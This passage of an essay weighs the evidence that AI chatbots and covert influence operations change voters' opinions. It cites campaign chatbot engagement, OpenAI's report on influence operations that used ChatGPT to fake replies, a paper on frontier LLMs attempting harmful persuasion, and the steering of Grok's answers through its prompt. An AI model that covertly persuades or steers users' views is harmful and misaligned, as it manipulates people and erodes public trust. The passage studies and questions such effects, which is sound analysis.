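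The evidence on campaign chatbots is better because they did hold conversations. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted by text message replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of a million targeted voters, that would be 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. If the long conversations shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation about basic income did, the campaign would gain about 360 to 710 votes. That supports Tadepalli's explanation that a real campaign, unlike an experiment, has to win people's attention first.

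Foreign governments have had the same difficulty. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five campaigns. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Models are much stronger now than in 2024, when the report came out, but better writing doesn't help an operation much if nobody reads its posts.

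Tadepalli also describes hundreds of fake accounts that the watchdog group Midas Project uncovered. The accounts argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He may well be right, but he did not measure their effect.

Felix Simon had reached a similar conclusion about elections in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He argues that people discount messages from sources they distrust and will probably treat chatbots the same way. He worries more that governments and the media will lose public trust by using AI carelessly. The police case is an example of such carelessness, since the force had to tell parliament that its evidence, and then its explanation of the evidence, was wrong.

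Tadepalli limits his argument to direct messages and sets aside an AI that controls a platform. His argument, like the case against AI disinformation, therefore has little bearing on the owner of a popular assistant.

### Whether successful manipulation would be visible

The usual reply to Tadepalli is that covert influence succeeds by going unnoticed. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, which are likely to be the clumsier ones. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* adds that researchers can't measure all persuasion, because an attempt that seems to fail may still leave some doubt or influence someone outside the test.

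A small effect would not be visible in election results either. In the example of a state with a million voters, stealth arguments changed 5,000 votes. That is half a percentage point, far less than the four-point polling error in the key midterm races, but it could decide a close contest.

But secrecy can't explain every absence of evidence, or no result could ever count against the theory. Larger effects are harder to hide. If a chatbot had changed the opinion of a tenth of the country, ordinary surveys would probably show the change, even if they couldn't identify the cause. The lack of any such finding is therefore a reasonable argument against very large effects so far, but it does little to rule out effects of one percentage point or less.

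Researchers could use known cases of steering to look for effects between these extremes. The New York Times dated the July 2025 changes to Grok's prompt to within a few days. With a survey that questioned the same people before and after those dates, researchers could compare how opinions changed among Grok users and users of other chatbots, both on the questions where Grok's answers changed and on those where they didn't. Grok users differ from other people in their politics, but that matters less when researchers compare changes in opinion. If only Grok users changed their opinions, and only on the affected questions, that would be good evidence that steering had worked.
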